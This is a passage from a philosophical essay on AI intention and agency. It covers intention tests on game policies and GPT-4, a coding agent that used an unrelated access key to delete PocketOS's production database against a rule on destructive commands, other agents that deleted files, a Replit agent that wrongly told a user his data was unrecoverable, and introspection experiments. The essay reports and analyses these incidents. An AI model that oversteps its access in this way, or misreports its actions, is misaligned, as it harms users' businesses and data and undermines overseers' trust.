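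The refinement about random circumstances covers cases where the outcome occurs by luck. Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and this counts as watching. On those nights the outcome the algorithm aims for occurs, but the algorithm doesn't intentionally cause it, because the app would have counted the user as watching whatever the algorithm had shown.

On this definition, as on Anscombe's account, the man who knew that the water was poisoned but was only doing his job didn't intend to poison the household, because he would have pumped for his wages even if someone else had been sure to poison them. But the definition doesn't cover everything that philosophers mean by intentional action, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. Davidson's gunman shot with the intention of killing his victim, but he didn't kill him intentionally, because the shot missed and the noise made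 a herd of wild pigs stampede and trample the victim to death.

### Testing game players and language models

We usually don't know a network's utilities, or whether it has any, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the definition. Under this version, a system intended a set of outcomes if fixing them would change its policy and fixing only some of them would not.

They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always follows the best policy after any such change, as long as it also drops its old policy when another is equally good. The second condition matters in the video example because comedy is exactly as good as addictive videos once the user is certain to watch. An algorithm that kept its old policy in a tie would go on showing addictive videos, and the behavioural test would miss its intention.

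For CoinRun, they consider what happens when the coin is directly in front of the character. The policy trained with the coin at the end of the level still carries on to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin, while the policy trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, so it did intend to get the coin. They add that a full test would have to check every set of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which isn't feasible, so the result for the first policy shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

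But putting a coin in front of the character doesn't quite guarantee the coin, since the character still has to take it. In the standard game, taking it also ends the level, so the second policy would stop heading for the end in any case. Its detours towards coins elsewhere are better evidence. For the first policy, a more direct test would be a conveyor belt that carries the character right whatever button the policy presses. If the policy kept pressing the right button, "getting further right" would fail the test as well, and we might have to conclude that the policy had no further goal in pressing it.

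Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The researchers count this as evidence that the model intended to get the user medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple case shows that not just any change in the user's message made the model stop.

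### Objections to the test

The test assumes that a system will adapt when an outcome becomes certain, but the system may be unable to detect this. The CoinRun policy receives only images of the screen. If the game credited it with a coin without showing this on screen, even a policy that had always gone for coins would behave as before. Similarly, a person will keep watering their plants if they don't know the plants will grow anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that the test works only if the researchers' causal model of the situation matches the system's own.

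The behavioural version also makes intention too common. A thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine is enough to keep the room warm, so it changes its behaviour when the outcome is guaranteed. Ward and colleagues concede that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and recommend it only for those that we can model well as maximising some utility. But a thermostat fits such a model rather well within its small range of situations. To exclude it, we would need a further condition, such as requiring the system to have a state that represents the outcome and can combine with different goals.

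Language models raise a different problem, because the guarantee adds text to the prompt, which can change the output for other reasons. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. It could help to compare a prompt in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If the model still refused, the guarantee would not explain the refusal.

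*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model reasoned in writing about which move to make on a grid. The researchers interrupted it and added a sentence stating that its second choice was the correct move. In the 201 cases they analysed, the model always switched to that move if it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. The added sentence did not guarantee any outcome, so a changed answer is weak evidence of intention unless other sentences of the same kind leave the answer unchanged.

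It can also be unclear whether a language model's behaviour has changed. Ward and colleagues count a difference in meaning as a change of policy, but two messages with different meanings, such as two hints about a banana, may serve the same purpose. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing tokens is often inadequate because a model's actions are only implicit in its text, and they propose comparing higher-level features instead. But someone must then choose the features, and that choice also determines the descriptions under which the model could count as acting.

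The same outcome can be a means to several ends, or only accompany them. If the policy that trained with varied coins stops running once it has a coin, its goal may have been the coin, the reward, or the end of the level. Researchers need further tests to distinguish these goals, just as they used the permeable wall to test the other policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an "intention quotient" and adds evidence from counterfactual versions of events. A graded measure is better suited to uncertain evidence, but researchers still have to decide which outcomes to measure.

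### Policy or agent

Researchers usually call the CoinRun player an "agent". Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, objects that this assumes what we should be trying to find out, as a detective would by calling one of the suspects "criminal". "Policy" is an accurate and neutral name for what training produces. Engineers already used the word "agent" in the 1990s, before modern neural networks, so the word can't reflect any discovery about how these networks work. Turner would call a policy's computation "agentic" only once there was evidence that it planned towards an internally represented goal, for example by forward search.

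Some people who commented on the post preferred to keep the word "agent" and correct its associations when necessary. Another commenter argued that a policy can't act because it is a mathematical function, and that only a system that runs the policy repeatedly, taking inputs from an environment and sending outputs to it, could be an agent. This is right, but it leaves open whether such a system is an agent.

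MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including Ward, offer a way to justify the stronger word. They say that agents do things for reasons, in the sense that the consequences of their behaviour drive it. For example, Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he would water the grass less if someone replaced it with a type that needs less water. A system can adapt in this way more or less quickly, more or less effectively, and to a wider or narrower range of changes.

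In CoinRun, this account gives different answers for the policy and the process that trained it. When researchers moved the coin during training, the process produced a policy that went for the coin, but when they moved it only after training, the policy ran past it. So the whole learning system adapts to where the reward is, over millions of steps, but the finished policy doesn't. The policy does adapt to pits and enemies in its way, which is why it seems natural to say it was trying to get to the right.

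A short list of rules might do the same, such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way". The 2022 version of the paper by Koch and colleagues includes a way to calculate whether a path through a grid was produced by an agent heading for a goal or by a "device" that reacts only to the square in front of it. For artificial paths that led to the goal's old location, the probability of an agent was 0.9999, and for paths that wandered at random until they joined a memorised route, it was 0.07. The researchers used these paths to illustrate the method and didn't apply it to the CoinRun policy, and they note that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in complex environments. A device that only presses right and jumps would explain much of what that policy does, so "policy" is the safer word for it. The case for "agent" is stronger for the policy that turned back for a coin it had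 passed, though the evidence is still its behaviour and not any state found inside it.

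## A language agent at a computer: from tokens to transactions

A language agent is a language model in a loop with memory and tools. The model writes text, a program carries out any commands in the text, and the results go back to the model as more text. The CoinRun policy could only move a character around a screen, but a language agent's tokens can buy a plane ticket or delete a company's records. In April 2026 an agent did delete a company's records, and the company's founder and the firm that hosted its data published accounts of it.

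### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's *staging* environment, which is for testing changes. Some login details didn't match. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it set about deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company.

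To do that, the agent needed an access key, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, without realising that it also gave full control of the company's Railway account. The agent used the key to send a single command. Nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the production database, which held the live records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates this to 24 April.

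The next morning, rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the missing data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### From tokens to missing bookings

At least six descriptions of what the agent did are true, and it did each thing by doing the one before.

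| Description | Link to the previous description |
|---|---|
| It emitted the tokens that spell out a command | |
| It ran the command | Convention: Cursor's software treats text in a certain format as a command |
| It asked Railway to delete a volume | Convention: Railway's rules say what counts as a valid request |
| It deleted the volume | Cause: Railway's servers carried out the request |
| It deleted the live database | Circumstance: the volume held that database |
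| It left rental firms without their bookings | Cause: the firms' software relied on the database |

These are three of the kinds of link that Goldman distinguished. On a computer, though, conventions and causes are closely connected, because a convention has no effect until someone builds it into a program. Text works as a command only if a program recognises it, whereas a chess move can be checkmate under the rules even if nobody notices.

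We can still separate the two by keeping the text the same and changing the rule, as Railway did within days. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the same request from a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs. If the agent had emitted the same tokens a week later, it would have scheduled a deletion that anyone at PocketOS could have cancelled.

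A convention can also give a small output a large effect. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an agent that ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` during routine maintenance. The first three names refer to project folders, but the last two characters, `~/`, stand for the user's whole home directory, so the agent also deleted years of work and family photos.

Crane's title turned out to be wrong in saying that the agent destroyed the data, because Railway also kept copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Whether a deletion destroys data can therefore depend on facts that neither the agent nor its user knows.

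### Which descriptions the agent was aiming at

The agent's earlier steps are the best evidence that it was trying to delete a volume. It searched unrelated files for a key, which makes sense as a means of sending Railway a request, and the request it sent contains the instruction `volumeDelete`. So "deleting the volume" is a good candidate for an intentional description. The agent's further aim was apparently to fix the login problem.

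Deleting the live database is different. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. If this is right, the agent resembles the gardener who sprayed grass killer by mistake. We can't confirm this from the command, because it identifies the volume by a string of letters and numbers and would be the same whatever the agent thought the volume contained.

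The agent wrote its explanation afterwards, and such statements can be wrong. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database and told him he could not restore it. He then restored it himself, as Fortune reported in *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

An experiment would be more informative than a confession. Engineers could return the agent to the moment before it sent the command and add a note that the volume holds live data. If the agent then stopped, that would suggest it deleted the volume partly because it mistook it for a staging volume. If it sent the command anyway, it would look more like the man who pumped poisoned water only because it was his job.

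The agent also admitted breaking a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. The rule it quoted is about git, a program for tracking versions of code, so it covers the deletion only by extension. Even if the agent had thought the rule applied, breaking it would have been a side effect, since nothing suggests that it deleted the volume in order to disobey.

Other agents have made similar mistakes. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that an agent rebuilding a testing environment treated links to files stored elsewhere as ordinary folders. It followed the links and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. The agent deleted the live files by clearing out the test environment, but only clearing out the environment looks like its aim.

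### What is basic for a language agent

Tokens are the smallest units the model emits, but they are poor candidates for basic actions in Hornsby's teleological sense. Engineers decide how to split text into tokens, and if they had split the command differently, the agent would still have done the same thing to the volume. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) say that recognisably agentic behaviour appears only in whole outputs and can't be reliably found in the model's activations. The second claim may be too pessimistic, since researchers found routes in the activations of the network that played Sokoban.

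Individual tokens are more like a typist's keystrokes, though they sometimes matter in themselves. For example, if a user asks for a paragraph without the letter "e", the model has to choose its words partly for their spelling.

A tool call, such as running a command, is a better candidate for a basic action. It is the first output that has an effect outside the text, and the first that a program can reject. It also fits the way the agent's work is organised. The agent had to look for the key it needed to send its request, but nothing suggests that it had to look up how to write a command. A finished software edit is usually too large to be basic, because the agent reads error messages between tool calls and changes what it does next.

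An agent's set of basic actions can also grow with practice, as a pianist's does. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe Voyager, an agent built on GPT-4 that plays Minecraft. When Voyager works out how to make a new item, it stores the instructions in a library and can later call them in a single step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that it calls these skills "as basic actions". The comparison with the pianist is good but imperfect, because Voyager, unlike the pianist, still has the steps written out.

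### Beliefs and desires

Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires a belief and a pro attitude. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading theories, language agents have both beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a language agent with a written biography and a memory made up of English sentences. A program selects the relevant memories, prompts a language model for a plan, and adds the plan to the memory. One resident, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every other resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

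*Dispositionalists* hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. *Interpretationists*, such as Davidson and Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as rational given them. The party planner fits both views well, since its many conversations would have little in common without the goal of a party. *Representationalists* require internal states that have content and cause behaviour in roughly the way common sense expects. The agent's memory contains sentences that influence what it does, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that its language of thought is English.

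The exceptions are theories that tie belief or desire to conscious experience, and theories that define them by the details of human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the first group adds a condition that most philosophers don't accept.

In the argument from representationalism, the step from a sentence's meaning to its role is too quick. A programmer could make the memory store every goal as its opposite and reverse it again before the model reads it. The file would then contain "cancel the party" while the agent sent out invitations. So besides finding the right English words in a file, we have to change them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match, as researchers did with the robots' written steps.

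If, before sending the command, the PocketOS agent had written that the volume belonged to staging, that sentence is a candidate for its mistaken belief. If the idea first appeared in its reply to Crane, a representationalist would have to look for the belief in the model's activations.

A marionette might behave just like a person who has beliefs, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need a way to exclude it. According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, they hold that a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A puppeteer's beliefs explain each movement of the marionette, but nobody at Cursor or Anthropic had any beliefs about this particular deletion, so this test does not exclude the agent.

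### Butlin's criterion and the gap between goals and desires

Butlin counts a system as a minimal agent if it learns to choose outputs for what they lead to. According to the slides, he applied this criterion to language systems in 2024. A model that has only learned to predict text is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether it adapts systematically to information within a conversation. A chatbot that has also had reinforcement learning from people's ratings qualifies, with a reservation. Its training rewards each reply separately, so it learns which tokens lead to a good reply but doesn't learn which replies lead to a good conversation. The Smallville residents qualify too. The clearest case is Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates each attempt and uses what it learns in the next.

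The case for counting low-level outputs as intentional actions is stronger for coding agents than for chatbots if the agents' training rewards the result of a long task. Reading an error message earns no reward in itself, but it can make a later repair possible, just as the left turn in the maze made exit 1 reachable.

Butlin denies that the Smallville residents have desires, even though they represent their goals. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing good about doing so. The man's state combines with his beliefs to cause behaviour, yet it seems to give him no reason to turn on a radio. Butlin concludes that desires must meet two further conditions. The system must use them in practical reasoning, meaning reasoning that is supposed to help it reach its goals. It must also acquire and revise them in ways that tend to make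 them fit together. The Smallville residents fail the second condition, because their designers fixed their goals and the residents reflect only on their memories.

The second condition seems too strong for intentional action, since a person can act on a passing urge that fits badly with everything else they want. But the man with the radios is still a problem for Davidson, who held that a reason justifies an action from the agent's own point of view. We can ask whether the PocketOS agent's goal of fixing the login problem was similarly isolated. It would be less isolated if the agent gave up the deletion when it learned that deleting would ruin the business it was working for.

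### Whether sampling rules out choice

Abdelwahab first explains the deletion by writing that the agent decided it was a reasonable step, and then by writing that a next-word predictor will do what a next-word predictor does. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that only the second kind of explanation is literally true.

To produce a token, a language model gives every possible token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

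*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A program draws one token at random with these probabilities. *T* is the *temperature*, which controls how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "delete" and "ask", and "delete" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the program draws "delete" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

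Keshet says that when a system samples a token, it selects at random without weighing alternatives or committing itself to one. Randomness alone can't be why this isn't a choice. If it were, we could turn a model into an agent that makes choices just by lowering the temperature, and nobody thinks that. Keshet agrees that freedom depends on authorship, not unpredictability.

An agent can also choose what to do at a higher level when its low-level outputs are partly random. The man at the pump moves his arm slightly differently each time without choosing the differences, but he still pumps water intentionally. If we restarted the PocketOS agent 100 times from the moment before the deletion, it might delete the volume in 95 of those runs, using differently worded commands. The wording would then be partly random, but the deletion would reflect how the agent responds to that situation.

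Sampling matters more when it decides between "delete" and "ask". If the agent deleted the volume in only half the runs, its aims might explain why it deleted the volume, but not why it did that *rather than* ask Crane. The same problem arises for people if, as some philosophers believe, their decisions are not fully determined by what came before. This limits how much an explanation can tell us, but it doesn't show that the person or the agent acted for no reason.

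Sampling complicates counterfactuals like the one about Larry's haircut, because we may only be able to say what the model *might* have written if the prompt had been different. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the existing method for generating such counterfactuals rests on an ambiguous interpretation of language models. Here it may be enough to compare how often the agent deletes the volume with and without a note about live data.

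### Meaning and ownership

The rest of Keshet's case doesn't depend on sampling. Keshet argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if its states mean something *to it* and it can take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. Keshet considers a language model's outputs similar, because training gives the model statistical patterns among tokens but no grasp of what the tokens refer to.

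Two of Keshet's supporting claims fit a coding agent badly. The first is that models learn to predict text and that sampling plays no part in their training. In reinforcement learning, a model does generate its own outputs during training, and the training adjusts it according to how well they score. Butlin's case for chatbots relies on this. The second claim is that tokens in a text-only model have meaning only in relation to other tokens. But when a coding agent writes a volume's name in a command, the volume may be deleted, and the next error message depends on whether it was. This may not be enough for the name to mean something to the agent, but it connects the agent's tokens to something other than text.

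Keshet extends the argument to models that write out their reasoning and compare several answers before giving one. These models select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or an external score, and not, in Keshet's view, because they recognise one reason as better than another. Describing the mechanism doesn't establish this claim. A neuroscientist could describe a person's deliberation as cells responding to chemical signals, and the person would still be weighing reasons. To show that a model isn't weighing reasons, we would have to find that its answers don't depend on which reasons are good.

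The objection about ownership is stronger. Keshet points out that a model may say in one context that people should keep promises and justify breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. A person who does this has contradicted themselves and can be asked to explain. But even if Keshet is right, the conclusion is about moral responsibility. The two-year-old who drags a chair to the counter to get a biscuit isn't morally responsible either, but still moves the chair intentionally.

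### Instability and the agent's boundaries

Perrier and Bennett raise a different doubt, about whether there is a stable agent there at all. They list four features of language models that cause trouble:

- *Statelessness.* The model keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next, unless someone puts that record into its input.
- *Stochasticity.* The same input can produce different outputs.
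- *Semantic sensitivity.* A small change of wording can change the output a great deal.
- *Linguistic intermediation.* The model receives descriptions of things, in tokens, and never the things themselves.

The first feature is less damaging than it sounds. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) compares a bare language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard plainly does things for reasons, with the help of his notes. A coding agent's record of its commands serves the same purpose during a task, and the PocketOS agent needed to keep track of its aim only long enough to find a key and use it.

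People also act on computers through language. An engineer who uses a terminal to delete a storage volume sees the same string of letters and numbers as the agent, but the engineer knows other things about the business that would probably prompt them to check.

Semantic sensitivity is the most serious of the four. Suppose the agent deletes the volume when told to "resolve the mismatch" but asks for help when told to "sort out the mismatch". Both instructions give it the same reasons, so no reason can explain the difference in its behaviour. People are also sensitive to wording, so a few such cases wouldn't prove much. But if they were common, we would have to doubt that the login problem was the agent's reason even in runs where it seemed to be.

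Perrier and Bennett also ask how to tell an agent from the model it runs on. Crane attributes the deletion to "Cursor running" Claude Opus 4.6. Neither part could have done it alone, because the model writes the requests and Cursor's software sends them. Many agents can also run on one model at the same time. It seems best to treat the whole loop of model and software as the thing that acted, just as we say that a person, not their brain, opened a door. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) draw a similar line in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*. They set a threshold for agency that language models don't yet reach, but they think models with a suitable structure around them might.

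### Goals of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models can count as agents if the mind consists of drawing inferences from representations, but they reject that view and propose three conditions taken from biology. An agent must produce and maintain itself, its norms must arise from what it needs to continue existing, and it must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three, and whether a substance is good or bad for it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

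By this standard, a language agent fails the first two conditions and partly meets the third. Engineers keep it running, its goals come from training and users, and nothing is at stake for it if the database disappears. But its loop lets it shape its own later inputs, so it does more than react to a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros describe its behaviour as structured by purposes, because it learned from text full of them, but not as purposeful.

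This may explain why a language agent doesn't *care* what it does, but it is hard to accept as a condition for intentional action. A person who couldn't die, feel hunger or come to any harm would still act intentionally if they pumped water to fill a neighbour's tank, although nothing they need depends on it. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that people also maintain an identity made up of habits and projects, and that this person still has one as a good neighbour. That answer makes the condition more plausible but less biological, and an agent that kept up its own long-term projects might then meet it.

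### Requests and other speech acts

The PocketOS agent asked Railway to delete a volume. Asking is what philosophers call a *speech act*, something we do in saying something, like promising or asserting. If speech acts require intentions, the third description in the hierarchy seems to assume what is in dispute.

The request to Railway probably doesn't depend on its sender having aims. In this respect it is more like a chess program's checkmate than a greeting. Abdelwahab says that Railway's system treated the command exactly as it would treat one from an automated script. The system checks the key and the format, and it would accept the same request from a program with no aims.

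In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel distinguish speech acts in the fuller sense from verbal signalling, in which a machine conveys information in words, as a satnav does. They argue that machines can also perform speech acts as *proxies* for people, even if the machines have no intentions. An agent that buys a plane ticket fits this account well, because it makes an offer to the airline on the user's behalf.

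The deletion is a poor fit for the idea of proxy action, because Railway took the request to come from the account holder but nobody at PocketOS had authorised it. Similarly, if a human assistant finds an employer's signature stamp in a drawer and uses it to cancel the office lease, the landlord may treat the letter as genuine, but the employer hasn't cancelled anything. If the agent was not a proxy, then either it made the request on its own behalf or there was no request in the full sense, only a string that Railway's system accepted.

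According to the PhilPeople abstract of Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's *AI Assertion* (2025), a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing and those it deals with can sanction it. The agent's written confession seems to describe what happened, but it is less clear how Crane could sanction the agent if the confession were false. Crane could complain or stop using it, but neither would affect the agent's later conversations unless someone retrained the model or added a note to its memory.

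Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the confession had no literal meaning, so it was not even false. But their second premise is close to the question we are trying to answer, so a defender of language agents' beliefs and desires would reject it.

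### Moral status and responsibility

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are interested in beliefs and desires because they bear on wellbeing. If a life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied, and language agents have desires, then things can go well or badly for them. Theories that count knowledge or achievement as good in themselves also support this conclusion. The theory that only pleasure and pain matter supports it less, though some philosophers explain pleasure itself in terms of desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't think any of this requires consciousness. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, also finds good reasons to count some beings without consciousness as welfare subjects, assuming that fulfilling desires is good for those who have them.

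On this view, the PocketOS agent may have suffered a small misfortune when it failed to fix the login problem. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply, in effect, that we shouldn't reject theories we accept for other reasons because of our intuitions about machines. They also appeal to caution. According to the slides, they imagine a button that pays ten dollars but has a 10% chance of torturing a real person, and they think the chance that some current systems have wellbeing is at least as high. Butlin's distinction between goals and desires blocks the argument for now, but it leaves open that agents which acquire and revise their own goals could have desires, and so wellbeing.

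Dung also thinks that agency may bear on moral status. Dung measures agency on five dimensions, so it would matter which of them counts toward moral status. A coding agent may plan well and have large effects on the world, but neither would be enough if moral status depends on acting for reasons of one's own.

Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, agree that people should remain responsible but think the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes. They apply this to recent lawsuits, including claims that a chatbot's provider is liable for wrongful deaths. They want courts to be able to apply rules that depend on whether an act was intentional without deciding that the system is a person, is conscious or has moral standing.

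We can hold several people responsible for the deletion at PocketOS, whatever we conclude about the agent. None of them intended it, but each could have prevented it. Crane blames Cursor for safeguards that failed and Railway for deleting live data without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's system made it too easy to create a key with more access than the work required. Crane had left one such key in a file where the agent could find it.

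## A language model asked whether it meant what it wrote

The PocketOS agent's explanation of its deletion could have been a memory of what it was aiming at, or a plausible story put together from the record of its commands. Anyone who asks a language model about its own output faces the same uncertainty. But researchers can look for the state that came before the output, change it, and see whether the model's later account changes too.

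### Planning a rhyme

A model can have meant a word only if something in it represented the word beforehand. Rhyming couplets are a good test, because the writer has to prepare for the last word of the second line. In an example from Anthropic, the first line ends with "grab it" and Claude's second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

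In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activation for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same changes at other positions in the text did not have these effects.

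Inserting the word changed the words leading up to it, so the insertion did more than force the line's ending. The model completes the couplet by writing a line that ends in "rabbit", and it writes that line partly by writing "like". A state that represents the line's ending helps select the earlier words, which is what Davidson's account requires once we leave out "belief" and "desire".

The evidence that the model was also aiming at a rhyme is weaker. "Habit" rhymes with "grab it" too, so when the model lost one rhyme, it found another. But the model carried on when its line was going to end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, whereas a poet who noticed this would look for a different ending.

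*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a strict test for planning of this kind, under which a model plans only if a representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, some models have a feature for "accountant" that makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes what they write. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

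The evidence from other models is mixed. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes changing the rhymes of many models by adding patterns to their activations. These results are compatible, because a model may respond to a pattern that researchers add even if it doesn't normally use such a pattern. So the rhyme result is good evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku but may not hold for every model that writes verse.

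### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Users of some models can write the beginning of the model's reply, called a *prefill*. The model reads the inserted words as part of its own turn. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefills to test whether a model can distinguish words it meant from words someone else supplied.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word came to mind. Before the model could answer, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

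In the second version, Lindsey altered the model's activations on the sentence, which came before the inserted word. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer and *v* is this pattern, the altered activation is

*h*′ = *h* + *sv*

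where *s* is a strength between 1 and 16. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as the word it had intended. It also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, along with variants trained to avoid refusals. Each test used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Lindsey measured the "apology rate", the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest falls in this rate, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Lindsey plots the rates without stating them as percentages. The often-quoted figure of about 20% comes from a separate experiment, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a "thought" that Lindsey had injected.

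Three controls make the result more convincing. A pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just responding to interference. The pattern for the prefilled word also did not have the same effect when Lindsey added it after the prefill, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence.

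The scoring makes the effect look somewhat clearer than it was. If the model first claimed the word and then retracted the claim, Lindsey did not count this as an apology. Opus 4.1 did this in the "bread" example, apparently because its explanation was too bizarre. Lindsey also used only one wording of the question, and points out that models never encounter such interference in training.

### What the model is checking

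Lindsey describes two ways a model might judge whether it meant what it wrote. It might work out from scratch what it would have said, or it might refer back to its earlier prediction of what it was about to say, which Lindsey calls its intention. Lindsey thinks the experiment supports the second.

But the task was to name a word that the sentence brought to mind. Adding "bread" to the activations on the sentence may have made "bread" a reasonable answer. The model could then have accepted the word because it seemed to fit the sentence, without using any record of what it had been about to say. The copying test shows that the wording of the sentence survived, but its associations may still have changed.

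The closest replication so far has a similar problem. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B to respond to a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its response. In one pair of requests, the first was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and the second was to describe haggis. A model stores numbers for every token it reads, which later computations can use. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for one request with those for the other.

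When the model had chosen a food freely, swapping in the haggis request could make it report that its own answer was a prefill. This worked for all eight topics at some point in the model's reply. When the researchers had prefilled "Haggis is", the same swap made the model stop reporting the prefill. Across the five topics they tried, the probability the model gave to "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

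G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored while it read the request. But the haggis request names haggis, so the swap also changed what the user seemed to have asked for. A model that only checked whether its answer fitted the request would give the same verdicts. A better test would swap the numbers between two runs with the same request in which the model was about to choose different foods.

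The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. So whichever explanation is right, the model makes this comparison when it has to report, and does not have to make it while writing.

Something else does seem to accompany it. G. and Lindsey measured how spread out a model's predictions were at each token, using the *entropy*

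*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token. After the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models had three to four times lower entropy on their own replies than on other text. When the researchers compared five such models, each had its lowest entropy on text it had written itself. A prefill that took the model away from its expected topic raised the entropy, and so did adding a pattern that represented surprise at the latest token.

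The model therefore responds to unexpected words even when no one asks about them, much as a person is jolted when the stairs end one step early. But this response did not produce the verdicts about prefills. The verdict stayed the same when G. and Lindsey added only the part of the swap's effect that involved surprise and entropy, while the rest of the effect was enough to change it.

### Recognising one's own work

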